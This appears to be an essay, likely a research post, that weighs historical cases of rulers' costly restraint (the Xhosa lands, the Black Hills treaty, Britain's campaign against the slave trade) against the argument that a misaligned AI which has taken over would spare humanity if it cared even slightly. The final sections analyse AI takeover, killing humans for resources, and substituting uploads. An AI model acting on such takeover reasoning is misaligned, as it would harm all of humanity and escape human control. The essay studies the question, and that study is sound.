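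The British government still wanted to save money in 1847, as it had in 1835. Earl Grey, by then colonial secretary, warned the colonists not to expect Britain to pay for another war of that kind. In 1835 leaving the Xhosa their land had looked cheap, but after a second war in twelve years ministers could believe that it meant paying for a war every decade, and that ruling the Xhosa directly would cost less. The scruple had also weakened, as Fairbairn's change of mind shows, so cost cannot explain the whole reversal.

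### The Black Hills

In 1866 and 1867 Red Cloud, a Sioux leader, fought the United States Army to keep settlers out of lands that an earlier treaty had recognised as Sioux. The government made peace at Fort Laramie in April 1868. According to a later Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw, the United States reserved about half of present-day South Dakota, including the Black Hills, for the "absolute and undisturbed use" of the Sioux. It promised to keep unauthorised outsiders away. No later sale of the land would be valid unless three quarters of the adult Sioux men signed it.

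This promise was easy to keep in 1868, because few white Americans wanted to live there. Prospectors had speculated about gold in the Black Hills since the 1830s, but no gold rush had followed. In the summer of 1874 the army sent an expedition into the hills under George Custer, and the newspaper correspondents who travelled with it reported gold. The country was in a depression, and prospectors set out at once.

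At first the government kept its word. In September 1874 General Philip Sheridan ordered troops to use force against companies of prospectors who tried to enter the Black Hills. But he also said he would give settlers "cordial support" if Congress ended the treaty rights, and newspapers published his instructions. General William Sherman, who commanded the army, compared keeping prospectors out to keeping Adam and Eve from the forbidden fruit. A historian of the Sioux later called the army's efforts to remove the trespassers "feeble".

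In 1875 federal commissioners offered the Sioux $400,000 a year to rent the Black Hills or $6 million to buy them. The Sioux leaders knew about the gold and refused to sell for less than $70 million. Federal revenue that year was about $288 million, so the purchase offer was 2 percent of it and the asking price was 24 percent. A federal commission later found that the hills had been worth $17.1 million in 1877, about 6 percent of 1875 revenue.

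When the talks failed, President Grant decided that the army should stop resisting the miners. In a letter of 9 November 1875 recording the decision, Sheridan wrote that Grant believed resistance "only increased their desire and complicated the troubles". The army was to carry out the order quietly and keep Grant's decision confidential. The treaty was still law, but the government had stopped enforcing it against its own citizens.

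A month later officials ordered Sioux who were hunting outside the reservation, as the treaty allowed, to return by 31 January or be treated as enemies. The winter made that impossible. The Sioux beat Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876 but lost the war, along with their weapons and horses. In August, Congress cut off the food they now depended on until they gave up the Black Hills. A new commission brought a finished text and collected signatures from about 10 percent of the men, instead of the 75 percent the treaty required. Congress made the text law in February 1877 and took well over seven million acres.

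The Sioux went to court in 1923 and lost in 1942. They tried again under a law of 1946, and in 1975 a federal court wrote that "a more ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings" would probably never be found in American history. Congress then removed a legal obstacle to their claim for interest. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the land's value in 1877, with interest at 5 percent a year from that date. Simple interest over 103 years comes to about $88 million, for a total of roughly $105 million, or less than one fiftieth of 1 percent of federal spending in 1980. A century earlier, honouring the treaty would have cost the United States something like 6 percent of a year's income, and it refused. When it acknowledged the wrong, the cost was about one three-hundredth of that share.

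The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. The fund now holds more than $2 billion, according to Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*. In the 1980s Senator Bill Bradley of New Jersey proposed returning about 1.3 million acres of federal land, mainly in the Black Hills. *A Complete Text of the Bradley Bill* (2020) attributes the bill's failure to divisions among the Sioux, but South Dakota's members of Congress also opposed it. Taxpayers across the country could pay the award without noticing, but the loss of the land would have fallen on people in one state.

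### When the price jumps after the promise

The written safeguards in the 1868 treaty did not help the Sioux when gold raised the value of their land. The three-quarters rule made it harder to buy the hills lawfully but did nothing to deter taking them unlawfully.

The Sioux also had little way of knowing how far the promise would hold. The cost of restraint, c, was close to zero from 1868 to 1874. Keeping the treaty in those years showed only that v, the most the government would give up, was more than almost nothing. That would be true of a government willing to give up a tenth of its income and also of one willing to give up only a thousandth. Good behaviour when restraint costs little is therefore poor evidence that it will continue when the cost is high.

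The failed purchase gives a rough idea of how much Washington would pay to honor its scruples. The government could have taken the hills in 1875 for little more than the cost of a war, and it offered $6 million to avoid doing so. That was about 2 percent of one year's revenue, and some of it was meant to buy peace, so the scruple itself was probably worth less. The government also paid for a year or so of half-hearted patrols. When restraint required more money than this, the government abandoned it.

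The same thing happened over a longer period in Chile, where the Spanish ban on enslaving Indians failed when a war made keeping it a greater sacrifice. The sacrifice can also shrink, as it did when opium's share of India's revenue fell, and a scruple that has survived as a stated objection can then take effect.

This matters for the low-cost survival argument, which depends on restraint continuing to take only a small share of the AI's resources. In the earlier example, the agent would give up a millionth of its resources and restraint took a billionth, so that share could rise almost a thousandfold before the agent's conduct changed. The Sioux had no such margin in 1868. But the share can jump much further than that, for instance if the AI has to compete with other AIs, and its earlier restraint would give no warning of what it would do then.

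### What it costs to restrain one's own side

The settlers' losses did not appear in the home government's accounts, but they determined how hard the settlers would resist, and so how many soldiers the government would have to pay for.

The cost of restraint depended on what it required soldiers to do. At the Cape they had to leave, which saved money, and the colonists could not replace them. In the Black Hills the army had to keep American citizens away from gold for as long as there was any to find, and the Homestake mine operated there until 2002. Congress had just limited the army to about 25,000 enlisted men for the whole country, and the miners and their friends could vote, while the Sioux could not. Restraint was harder still in Peru, because Charles would have needed an army to make the settlers obey, and the settlers were the only army he had there.

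Restraint was also harder to enforce when the enforcers did not share the scruple behind it. Each government had to act through people who were closer to the settlers than to the ministers, and who often thought the ministers were wrong. Núñez Vela's own judges arrested him. Sheridan said publicly that he hoped Congress would open the land he was guarding. D'Urban had lost the argument in London, but he was still governor at the Cape and used the king's hesitation to delay.

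The comparison with AI may not hold here. A single AI that directly controlled every machine it used would have no settlers to police and no viceroy who could disobey, so restraint would only mean giving up resources. The three governments' failures are weaker evidence about such an AI than about a group of AIs with different goals, or an AI that has to work through agents it cannot fully control.

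### Were the scruples only a cover for thrift?

A more cynical reading of these cases is that scruples prevailed only when they suited rulers' finances, and were perhaps never more than polite language for decisions about money. Glenelg gave back land that Britain did not want to pay for, and his successors annexed it once they thought that would be cheaper. Protecting the Indians would have moved tribute from the conquerors to Charles V, and the Internet Modern History Sourcebook describes a struggle between settlers who wanted a feudal society and officials who wanted to preserve royal power. The United States honoured its treaty while the land seemed to be worth little.

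The Cape is the best case for this reading and the one where we can test it most closely. If Glenelg had cared only about expense, he would have had no reason to tell a victorious governor that the enemy had been in the right. Doing so offended the army and the colonists and did nothing to lower the cost of withdrawal. He also ordered an inquiry into the death of Hintsa, the Xhosa paramount chief, whom colonial troops had shot in 1835 as he tried to escape. The inquiry saved no money either. The court found that somebody had cut off Hintsa's ears but could not establish who.

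The material Glenelg collected was also about justice. Holloway's *The Glenelg-D'Urban Dispute* examines a volume of 37 unsigned letters that Glenelg kept to defend his decision if it was later challenged. Holloway attributes ten of them with certainty, and another five probably, to John Philip, who headed the London Missionary Society's work in southern Africa and was Fairbairn's father-in-law. Missionaries wrote most of the others whose writers he could identify. When D'Urban accused Glenelg of relying on anonymous informants, Glenelg replied in 1837 that he had read the letters but set them aside as unfit to support government policy. Holloway treats this as a retreat from what Glenelg had written in 1835.

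Lancaster reports a different view, from the historian James Roxborough, who studied the drafts of the despatch and thought Glenelg had relied more on evidence given to a House of Commons committee on the treatment of native peoples in British settlements. Over three years the committee held 54 public sittings and heard 45 witnesses, 33 of them about the Cape. In the margin of one draft Glenelg wrote that the king "could never consent to consult expediency at the expense of justice". He may have intended the line for the final text, so it does not prove what he thought in private. But whether he relied more on the letters or the committee, his sources dealt mainly with how the colony had treated the Xhosa and much less with what the province would cost.

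D'Urban's own side saw justice as the obstacle. His aide-de-camp, Captain George Beresford, went to London to defend the annexation and met both Glenelg and the king. In September 1835 he reported that everyone there was already calling the territory the New Province and that Britain would probably keep it. The "only little stumbling block", he wrote, was "the question of abstract justice". Beresford was an optimist and misjudged Glenelg, but he had good reason to report an objection about money if he had heard one.

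The wish to save money does not easily explain two cases outside the Cape: the Spanish ban on slavery, which cost the Crown its share of the captives, and the award of 1980, which saved the United States nothing. But these sums were small, so we can conclude only that governments would pay something for a scruple, not that any of the three would have paid much. Glenelg probably meant what he wrote, but justice and economy both favored his order, so we cannot tell from it how much he would have spent if they had conflicted.

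## A costly scruple that held: Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain's scruples about the Atlantic slave trade held, unlike rulers' scruples in the cases of the Cape, Peru and the Black Hills. In 1807 Parliament banned a trade that British merchants dominated, and abolitionists expected other countries to follow. Most did not, so the ban cost Britain more than its supporters had predicted. British governments kept it, and also spent the next sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave ships.

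Britain had a great deal to lose from ending the slave trade. Its ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, according to Kaufmann and Pape, and its colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar with slave labour. Sugar from the British West Indies was worth about 4 percent of national income. After 1807 the planters could no longer import slaves, and in 1833 Parliament voted to free those they already had. The Royal Navy stationed warships off West Africa, and diplomats bargained with other governments for the right to search their ships. Slavers evaded the treaties by changing flags, and between 1811 and 1850 they still carried an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic each decade. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil finally agreed to stop the trade. Cuba, the last large importer, banned it in 1867.

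### What the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape call an action costly and moral only if its advocates justify it on moral grounds, it harms the country's material interests on balance, and its strongest supporters pay part of the cost. They estimate that Britain lost about 1.8 percent of its national income a year to the campaign from 1808 to 1867, and about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease. The table gives their estimate of each kind of loss and who bore it.

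| Source of loss | Yearly average, percent of national income | Who lost |
|---|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05 | Taxpayers |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 | Taxpayers |
| Customs revenue | 0.08 | The treasury |
| The slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 | Slave merchants and their suppliers |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17 | Manufacturers and merchants |
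| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 | Manufacturers and merchants |
| Carrying sugar | 0.23 | Shipowners |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24 | Consumers |
| Total as printed | 1.78 | |
| Sum of the rows | 1.95 | |

The rows add up to 0.17 more than the printed total. The figure for exports to West Africa is also 0.17, so Kaufmann and Pape may have left that row out of the total, perhaps because it overlaps with supplies to slave traders. They cite their own calculations for the table but do not list them in the article's references, so readers cannot check. Both totals are close to 2 percent.

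About three quarters of the cost was business that British firms lost. Spending on suppression and compensation came to only 0.14 percent of national income a year, less than the 0.23 percent of national product that rich countries averaged in foreign aid without commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996. If the rows for lost business count the full value of the lost trade, they overstate the loss, because the ships, money and workers that left the trade could earn something elsewhere.

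Lester is right that only the 0.05 row covers the West Africa Squadron's patrols. People raising money for a memorial to the squadron recently claimed that the patrols alone took half the naval budget and 2 percent of national income. They confused spending with lost trade. The lost trade is still part of the cost of restraint, even though nobody spent it.

In the thirty-five years after 1807, sugar output in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled. By 1850 Britain's colonies grew only 15 percent of the world's sugar, down from 55 percent in 1805. Abolition does not account for the whole fall, because Cuba and Brazil had far more uncleared land and would probably have increased their share anyway.

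The campaign also made enemies. French anger at British searches broke out in 1841 and helped keep the two countries apart for several years. Britain turned to Russia, which it distrusted more than France. Also in 1841, Britain had a war scare with the United States.

### Was slavery already dying?

If slavery was already losing money when Parliament acted, restraint cost Britain little, and the campaign is no evidence against the view that cost decides whether rulers' scruples hold. Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the Caribbean sugar colonies were in decline, that British industrial capitalism had less use for them, and that abolitionists used moral outrage to hide economic motives. Leon-Ablan (2024), in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, quotes his description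 of their campaign as "one of the greatest propaganda movements of all time".

The best-known reply is Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977), named for the economic damage he thought abolition did to Britain. Kaufmann and Pape take Drescher's side. Britain's shares of the slave trade and of world sugar were both still rising in 1805, and the West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 percent in 1803–07. They call Williams's account of decline discredited, but it has lasted better outside that debate. In History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?*, the historian James Walvin calls an economic explanation derived from Williams this century's general consensus.

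The trade figures support Drescher on 1807, but the ban looked affordable that year for other reasons too. Britain was at war with nearly every other slave-trading nation and would have attacked their ships anyway. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, adds that victory at Trafalgar had secured British control of the seas, and that MPs knew the United States Congress would probably end slave imports in 1808 and did not want the Americans to take the moral credit. Much of the cost came after 1814, when peace let foreign slavers expand.

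Williams has a better case for 1833. By the 1820s few people in Britain would buy Caribbean property, and new restrictions on moving slaves between colonies had made them hard to sell. Slave revolts lowered owners' profits further. Using records from Jamaica, Leon-Ablan shows that after a large revolt, slave prices and exports fell and the colony spent more on soldiers and police.

He then compares the votes of MPs from 192 English and Welsh boroughs. MPs were more likely to support abolition if more of their borough's residents owned slaves in colonies that had revolts, and he estimates that this added between 37 and 43 votes. These boroughs were no more likely to elect candidates who had pledged to support abolition. Leon-Ablan therefore suggests that slave owners voted for unpledged candidates and then pressed them to support a bill with generous terms. If so, some of the votes for emancipation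 came from people who would now lose little by giving up slavery, in large part because of the slaves' revolts.

### Buying out the slave owners

The terms were generous to the owners, who received £20 million in compensation. The slaves received nothing and had to keep working for their former owners for several years as "apprentices". The sum was about 5 percent of a year's national income and, as Lester notes, 40 percent of the government's annual revenue. Britain already had a debt of £800 million, and Kaufmann and Pape report that repaying the compensation was expected to require a 4 percent rise in all taxes for ten years. Averaged over the sixty years of the campaign, the £20 million comes to the 0.09 percent of national income a year in their table.

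Most abolitionists opposed the payment because they believed nobody could rightfully own a person. Working-class radicals objected to giving their taxes to rich planters. Parliament paid because most MPs came from the propertied classes and did not want to set a precedent for taking property without compensation. Abolitionists had expected Parliament to pay, and in 1825 the Anti-Slavery Society estimated the likely cost at about £33.6 million.

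Compensation changed who paid for restraint. When Charles V tried to take the Spanish settlers' encomiendas without paying them, the settlers of Peru rebelled. The British planters lost their slaves but received money, which many wanted, and Leon-Ablan notes that the prospect of it made a colony like Jamaica less likely to declare independence first. Millions of British taxpayers each paid a little instead. The government borrowed the money and made the last payments on the debt in 2015, according to *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

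### Why the Dissenters were willing to pay

By the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons thought slavery wrong, and after a court decision in 1772 any slave who reached Britain became free. But although people disapproved of the slave trade and colonial slavery, no sizeable group in Britain tried to end either before the early 1780s.

The people who changed this were mostly Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, including Quakers, Baptists, Congregationalists and Methodists. They believed that God punished nations as well as individuals. A Quaker pamphlet of 1783 asked whether so great a sin could go unpunished, and many people took the loss of the American colonies that year as a sign of God's anger. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen asked why a country with such good institutions still faced war and the threat of revolution, and told readers to look for the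 reason in Africa and the West Indies. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, had written in 1774 that if free people could not work the sugar islands, it would be better to leave the islands uncultivated for ever.

Dissenters also had grievances at home. They had to pay tithes to the Church of England and marry in its chapels, and the law barred them from universities and many offices. Planters in the West Indies harassed Dissenting missionaries with the support of Anglican clergy, and the Church owned two slave plantations on Barbados. To many Dissenters, the planters, the bishops and the aristocracy were parts of one corrupt system, and opposing slavery was a way to reform England.

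Kaufmann and Pape conclude that concern for Africans as fellow human beings was enough to make Britons condemn slavery but could not have made them sacrifice so much to end it. They suspect that people almost never care enough about foreigners to accept large losses for their sake alone. This is a conjecture based on one campaign and the scarcity of others like it, but other work on the movement gives it some support. According to *The Moral Geography of British Anti-Slavery Responsibilities* (2012), a sense of national complicity was crucial in getting individual Britons to sign petitions or give up slave-grown produce. They felt responsible for British slavery in a way that they did not for slavery in general.

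The Dissenters feared divine punishment because they thought slavery was wrong, so their fear depended on a moral objection, even though it resembles prudence more than a scruple. The fear also made that objection much stronger. It raised v, the most they would give up, well above what sympathy alone would have produced. Some would have put no limit on v, since they thought the country's survival was at stake.

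### The saintly logroll

The Dissenters were too few to impose this on the country. Their three largest groups made up about 3.5 percent of adults in 1807 and 6 percent by the mid-1830s. Before 1806, about thirty MPs, nicknamed the Saints, were firmly committed to ending the slave trade, and the West India planters and merchants had roughly as many MPs on their side.

Politicians often build majorities by logrolling, in which two groups vote for each other's projects. The Saints had nothing to trade, because they would not compromise on slavery and disagreed with each other about almost everything else. Instead, a larger party accepted the cost of their programme because it needed the popularity or the votes that came with it, although the Saints promised nothing in return. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll".

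Ending the slave trade in 1807 benefited Britain's rulers mainly by making them popular. Only a small minority of men could vote, and the landowners who controlled Parliament faced demands to extend the vote and give Catholics political rights. Ending the slave trade was easier to concede, because the losses would fall mostly overseas and it wouldn't change who held power at home. It was the most that the Whigs, the more reform-minded party, could get.

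After Parliament gave more men the vote in 1832, Dissenters made up about a fifth of the electorate, and politicians could win votes by opposing slavery. In the election that year, anti-slavery societies published lists of candidates who had promised to support emancipation, and voters elected between 140 and 200 of them. The next spring the societies sent Parliament more than 5,000 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters. From 1835 to 1857 the gap between the two main parties was never more than 16 percent of the vote, so either party could lose office by offending the Dissenters.

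A small group with a very strong scruple thus got the whole British state to act as if it shared that scruple. This was possible only because many people with different views had to agree on what the state did. A single AI that cared slightly about humans would presumably contain no such group, so its slight care would itself have to outweigh the cost of restraint. Several powerful AIs that needed each other's cooperation might be more like the British Parliament, if one of them cared about humans far more than the others did.

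### Did voters know what they were paying?

The campaign shows a scruple outweighing its cost only if Britons knew there was a cost. Kaufmann and Pape think that Britons knew the campaign was expensive, and some certainly did. In 1789, a group of 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade, though they said they expected to lose exports to Africa. Liverpool, the centre of the trade, replaced its pro-slavery MP with an abolitionist in 1806. Opponents publicised the likely costs at every stage, and the £20 million shocked a Parliament that was trying to cut taxes.

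Abolitionist leaders, however, usually played down the cost of each new step. They wrongly predicted that other countries would give up the trade too and that free workers would grow sugar as cheaply as slaves. The largest losses, from the growth that the West Indies might have had with more slaves, were also the hardest to see. Ordinary people could see the costs of suppression, the £20 million in compensation and dearer sugar, which together come to 0.38 percent of national income a year. That was still a lot to pay for the benefit of foreigners, but it was about a fifth of the full estimate.

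### Cheap sugar and the naval squadron

The scruple gave way to price most clearly in the dispute over sugar. Until 1846 Britain charged higher duties on foreign sugar than on sugar from its own colonies. After emancipation this favoured sugar grown by free workers, but it cost British consumers between £5 million and £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. Since £20 million was about 5 percent of national income in 1833, the yearly cost was probably a little over 1 percent of national income.

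In 1841 the Whig government proposed to end the difference in sugar duties. Abolitionists objected that Britain would be buying slave-grown sugar and encouraging Cuba and Brazil to import more slaves. Many of them also believed in free trade, but most put opposing slavery first. Thirty-three Whig MPs deserted the government, and it fell. Five years later Parliament voted to equalise the duties. Sugar production in Cuba and Brazil rose sharply, and by the late 1840s slavers were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, only slightly fewer than at the peak in the 1780s. Some MPs continued to object. In 1850 one told the Commons that the sugar duties mattered to the West India colonies and still more to "the interests of humanity" (Hansard).

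Consumers paid about as much for sugar in 1841 as in 1846, so a price rise cannot explain why the abolitionists won in 1841 and lost in 1846. Kaufmann and Pape point to the opposition. Cheap sugar was popular, and 1846, the year Parliament repealed the duties on imported grain, was the only time a mass movement organised against the abolitionists. In Peru and the Black Hills, too, the people who stood to lose from restraint were numerous and determined, and the government gave way.

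MPs criticised the patrols soon afterwards. In March 1848 one told the Commons that all the blood and money Britain had spent on them had been "poured forth in vain" and had made the trade crueller. He said naval experts thought the entire fleet could not blockade 6,000 miles of coast (Hansard). Two years later William Hutt, an MP who had long opposed the patrols, moved that Britain abandon the treaties that prevented it from recalling the squadron. William Gladstone supported him, arguing that the policy had failed in every respect and had discouraged Brazil from adopting more humane laws, according to a summary of the debate on Dickens Journals Online. The prime minister, Lord John Russell, replied that Hutt was asking Britain to reverse a system that had won many triumphs for humanity.

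Hutt's motion failed, but the vote is weak evidence of how MPs felt about the patrols. Russell had made it a question of confidence, so a vote for Hutt was also a vote to bring down the government. The Spectator complained that the House had decided on an "irrelevant issue" and never judged the motion on its merits. Hutt raised the subject again in 1858, and after another division he refused to accept that the result showed the House's real feeling (Hansard).

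*The Long Campaign* (2025), by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, studies such votes more systematically, using archival data they assembled on the patrols and on attempts in Parliament to end them. Marginal Revolution reports that the study found ideology was the dominant factor in support for the patrols, and takes this as evidence that moral principle drove the whole campaign.

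The finding is less damaging to the price view than it first appears. Suppression cost an average of 0.05 percent of national income a year. Even if the patrols cost four times as much at their height in the 1840s, that was only about a fifth of what consumers had been paying for free-grown sugar. An MP who voted to keep the ships paid almost nothing personally. The low-cost hypothesis predicts that convictions will explain behaviour best under these conditions. A stronger test would be whether ideology explains the sugar vote of 1846 equally well.

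Lester quotes the historian David Eltis, who found that the squadron's size depended on the navy's other needs and on the chances of success. It had fewer than ten ships before 1835 and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. It shrank sharply in 1840, when Britain was assembling its first expedition for the Opium War, and again during the Crimean War of 1854–56, but the navy never withdrew the patrols altogether. Even at its peak, the squadron used about 15 percent of the navy's warships and nearly 10 percent of its men.

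Historians disagree about how much the navy's patrols achieved. The patrols captured some 1,600 vessels and took about 150,000 people off them, though Lester disputes the claim that the navy simply set these people free. Eltis thought the patrols did very little to end the trade. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with eliminating about 80 percent of it, but those efforts include the coercion of Brazil and Cuba.

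No single value of v fits Britain's conduct. Parliament abolished the slave trade while the trade was flourishing, and in 1833 it paid 5 percent of a year's national income to free the slaves. In 1846 it refused to go on paying a little over 1 percent a year to keep out slave-grown sugar. Even if a single large payment is easier to accept than a smaller one with no end date, that doesn't explain why the sugar duties survived in 1841. Price mattered throughout. It helped decide the size of the squadron, made slave owners more willing to sell, and gave supporters of cheap sugar a reason to organise. The scruple held despite the price when people who thought the nation's soul was at stake also had votes the government needed.

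## The case that slight care would be enough to spare humanity

The Dissenters' scruple was unusually strong, so it held even though it required a large sacrifice. The low-cost survival argument concerns the opposite case, in which the scruple is weak but the sacrifice it requires is even smaller.

The argument took its present shape in 2023, in an exchange between Nate Soares and Paul Christiano. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff expect advanced AI to kill everyone unless governments stop its development. His *But why would the AI kill us?* explained why an AI truly indifferent to humanity would destroy all life on Earth. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He replied that the dispute depended on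 whether an AI would care a tiny amount about humans, and that Soares had not addressed this. Soares answered that he had left the question out on purpose.

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, sided with Christiano in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) and put rough probabilities on the steps. He warned that these were low-effort notes on a very speculative subject.

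### What an AI would gain by killing everyone

AIs that had taken over and held effectively all power might still kill people to remove a threat, to use the matter and energy that people depend on, or to avoid a delay. Christiano thought the threat was negligible for a very powerful AI, though not for a weaker one still fighting for control. He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion using far less than a trillionth of its resources. Burning the living world for energy would speed up the AIs' growth only slightly.

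An AI would also give up little by leaving people the energy they need. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and the Sun is one of perhaps a hundred billion stars in one galaxy. An AI that expected to use all those stars would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth its sunlight.

The AIs would give up more by delaying. Greenblatt writes that a rapid industrial expansion could kill everyone if the AIs heated the planet until the oceans boiled, stripped the biosphere for energy and material, or took Earth apart. To keep people alive, the AIs would have to shelter them first or postpone the most destructive work. Greenblatt thinks this would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Christiano also guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He added that it would be hours or days if AI develops as abruptly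 as Soares's institute expects.

A month matters to an AI with cosmic ambitions because the universe is expanding ever faster. Some galaxies are already so far away that a ship leaving today could never catch them, and more pass out of reach every year. In the standard cosmological model, a ship launched now at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are currently up to about 16.5 billion light years away. A ship that leaves a year later falls about one light year short of that. Since the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, the share of the reachable universe lost in a year is about

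3 × 1 ÷ 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in 5.5 billion. Slower ships would reach fewer galaxies, but the share lost each year would be of the same order. The last column of the table applies each share to $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly income.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Same share of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.02 trillionths | $2 |
| One day | 0.5 trillionths | $50 |
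| One month | 15 trillionths | $1,500 |
| One year | 180 trillionths | $18,000 |

Christiano put the gain from killing humans at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. By this arithmetic, a billionth corresponds to a delay of five and a half years and a trillionth to a delay of two days, so a month falls well inside his range. Greenblatt's claim that the AI would lose well under a billionth holds even if the delay lasts a year.

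None of the rulers in the historical cases could have shown restraint by giving up so little. Even the 1980 award to the Sioux took a share of the year's federal spending more than ten million times larger than the share an AI would lose through a month's delay. But the Sioux award is measured against a single year's spending, while the AI's loss is measured against everything it could ever reach. An AI that cared mainly about the next few years would not see the delay as a small loss.

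The loss is huge in absolute terms. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion. A month's delay would therefore lose about a sixteenth of a galaxy, or some 6 billion stars, which is roughly three quarters of a star per living person. An AI that traded lives against stars at a fixed rate would accept the delay only if it valued each person at least that much. An AI that set aside a fixed share of whatever it had for humans would need a share of only 15 trillionths. Christiano and Greenblatt describe slight care as a share, but critics dispute that it would take that form.

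### Earth, a shelter or an upload

Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth, in the sense of avoiding catastrophic damage to its environment, would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people alive in a shelter would take less. Keeping people only as uploads, digital copies of their brains that run on computers, would take less still. He estimates that uploads would take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, equivalent to a two-day delay, or perhaps less.

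An AI that cared only slightly about humans would have some reason to satisfy that preference with as few resources as possible. In a comment under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, its author accepts that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could skip even uploading. It could instead restart humanity later, when this was no longer inconvenient, from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs posing as humans to form the first society. Humanity would still have a future, but everyone now alive would die.

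Greenblatt defines death broadly enough to include some of the bleakest outcomes that might otherwise count as survival. He counts an upload as a death unless the person would accept it on reflection. He also counts any change made without informed consent that leaves someone a radically different person, such as an AI rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it. He defines extinction as the death, in this sense, of every human in the universe within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. People who think no upload could be them would have to raise his estimates of deaths.

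### Why a faint preference would settle the matter

If restraint takes 15 trillionths of an AI's resources, the AI will hold back whenever v, the largest share it would give up, is greater than that. Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that on many aims, such as protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, and showing respect to gods whose existence they doubt. An AI would kill everyone merely for resources only if it cared less about humans than people care about nearly everything they have ever spent money on.

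The same reasoning applies to hostile preferences. Christiano wrote that so few resources are at stake that a tiny wish for humans to die would outweigh them too. Training makes humans prominent in an AI's world, so the AI might end up with peculiar wishes about them. Greenblatt thinks wishes to kill are unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people alive now. A wish to use Earth for something else would not have to kill people either, since the AI could move them elsewhere first.

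Empires often harmed people because they wanted something from them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* identifies this motive as the main difference between earlier oppressors and AIs. Farmers treat animals cruelly because the cruelty is part of a profitable process, and conquerors treated subject peoples badly for similar reasons. A technologically mature superintelligence would not have this motive because it would have no use for human labour.

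In the encomiendas and the opium trade, the profit came from Indian labour and Chinese customers. The Black Hills and Queen Adelaide Province are closer to the AI case in motive, because settlers there wanted the land and the Sioux and the Xhosa were in the way, as humans would be in the way of an industrial expansion. But an AI would give up far less by sparing humans than the settlers would have by leaving the land alone. The prospectors of 1874 had nowhere comparable to go, while an AI would have billions of other galaxies.

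### Why slight care seems likely

The remaining step is to show that a misaligned AI would probably care about humans at all. Christiano began with humans, the only intelligent species we can observe. The care he had in mind was wanting a weaker party to get what it actually wants. People kill cows for meat, but they would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain, and they care a little about what the cows prefer. He thought it safe to say that humanity would give up well over a millionth of its resources to protect the preferences of whatever weak beings exist.

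A millionth of the world's income is $100 million a year, and governments and charities already spend many times that on wildlife conservation. An AI with a v of one millionth would tolerate a delay of about 5,500 years, which is 66,000 times as long as a one-month delay.

The history of empires supports the premise about people. The governments in the earlier cases failed when restraint would have taken a sizeable share of a year's revenue or committed them to years of military operations. Those failures are no evidence that the same governments would have refused if restraint had taken only a billionth. Washington's offer for the Black Hills and Britain's patrols against slave ships both amounted to a far larger share than that. Even if prudence or the pursuit of votes explains most of these sums, the share explained by scruple is probably far more than a millionth. But these rulers and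 the people in their power were all human.

Christiano therefore needed reasons to think slight care would appear in other kinds of mind. Humans have some kindness towards strangers and animals, though nothing deliberately produced it. A trace of kindness uses almost none of its owner's resources, so there is hardly any pressure to remove it, and whether a mind has one depends on the quirks of how it formed. He also expected an AI's preferences to be messy. If they come from many loosely related parts, there are more chances for one of them to be kind than if the AI has a single tidy goal.

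Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky think kindness is peculiar to humans. One objection of this kind is that people admire a trait they happen to have and assume other minds must share it. Christiano answered that this charge would be fair if people had predicted that AIs would love art because humans do. But he argued that any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it. The question therefore doesn't depend on human tastes, and the human example is evidence, though it is only one example.

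Yudkowsky had also listed special circumstances behind human kindness, including our ancestors' need to trade favours, our habit of understanding others by empathy, and religion. Christiano thought a long list helped his side. Humans could easily be an extreme case if kindness depended on a single accident, but this is less likely if it is the sum of ten or more small influences. Another kind of mind would probably have a different set of influences, but sums of many parts tend to vary less. The argument holds only if the influences on AIs are as likely to favour kindness as those on humans, and Christiano argued that they are.

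His main evidence was the way developers make AIs. Language models learn to imitate writing by people, who are mostly at least a little kind, and developers then reward them for behaving kindly towards the people they deal with. These seem like stronger pressures towards kindness than evolution put on our ancestors. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* relies on the same evidence, and suggests that human writing, or weakly successful attempts to instil good values, might leave an AI about as concerned for us as we would be for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Few people would let the octopuses die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources.

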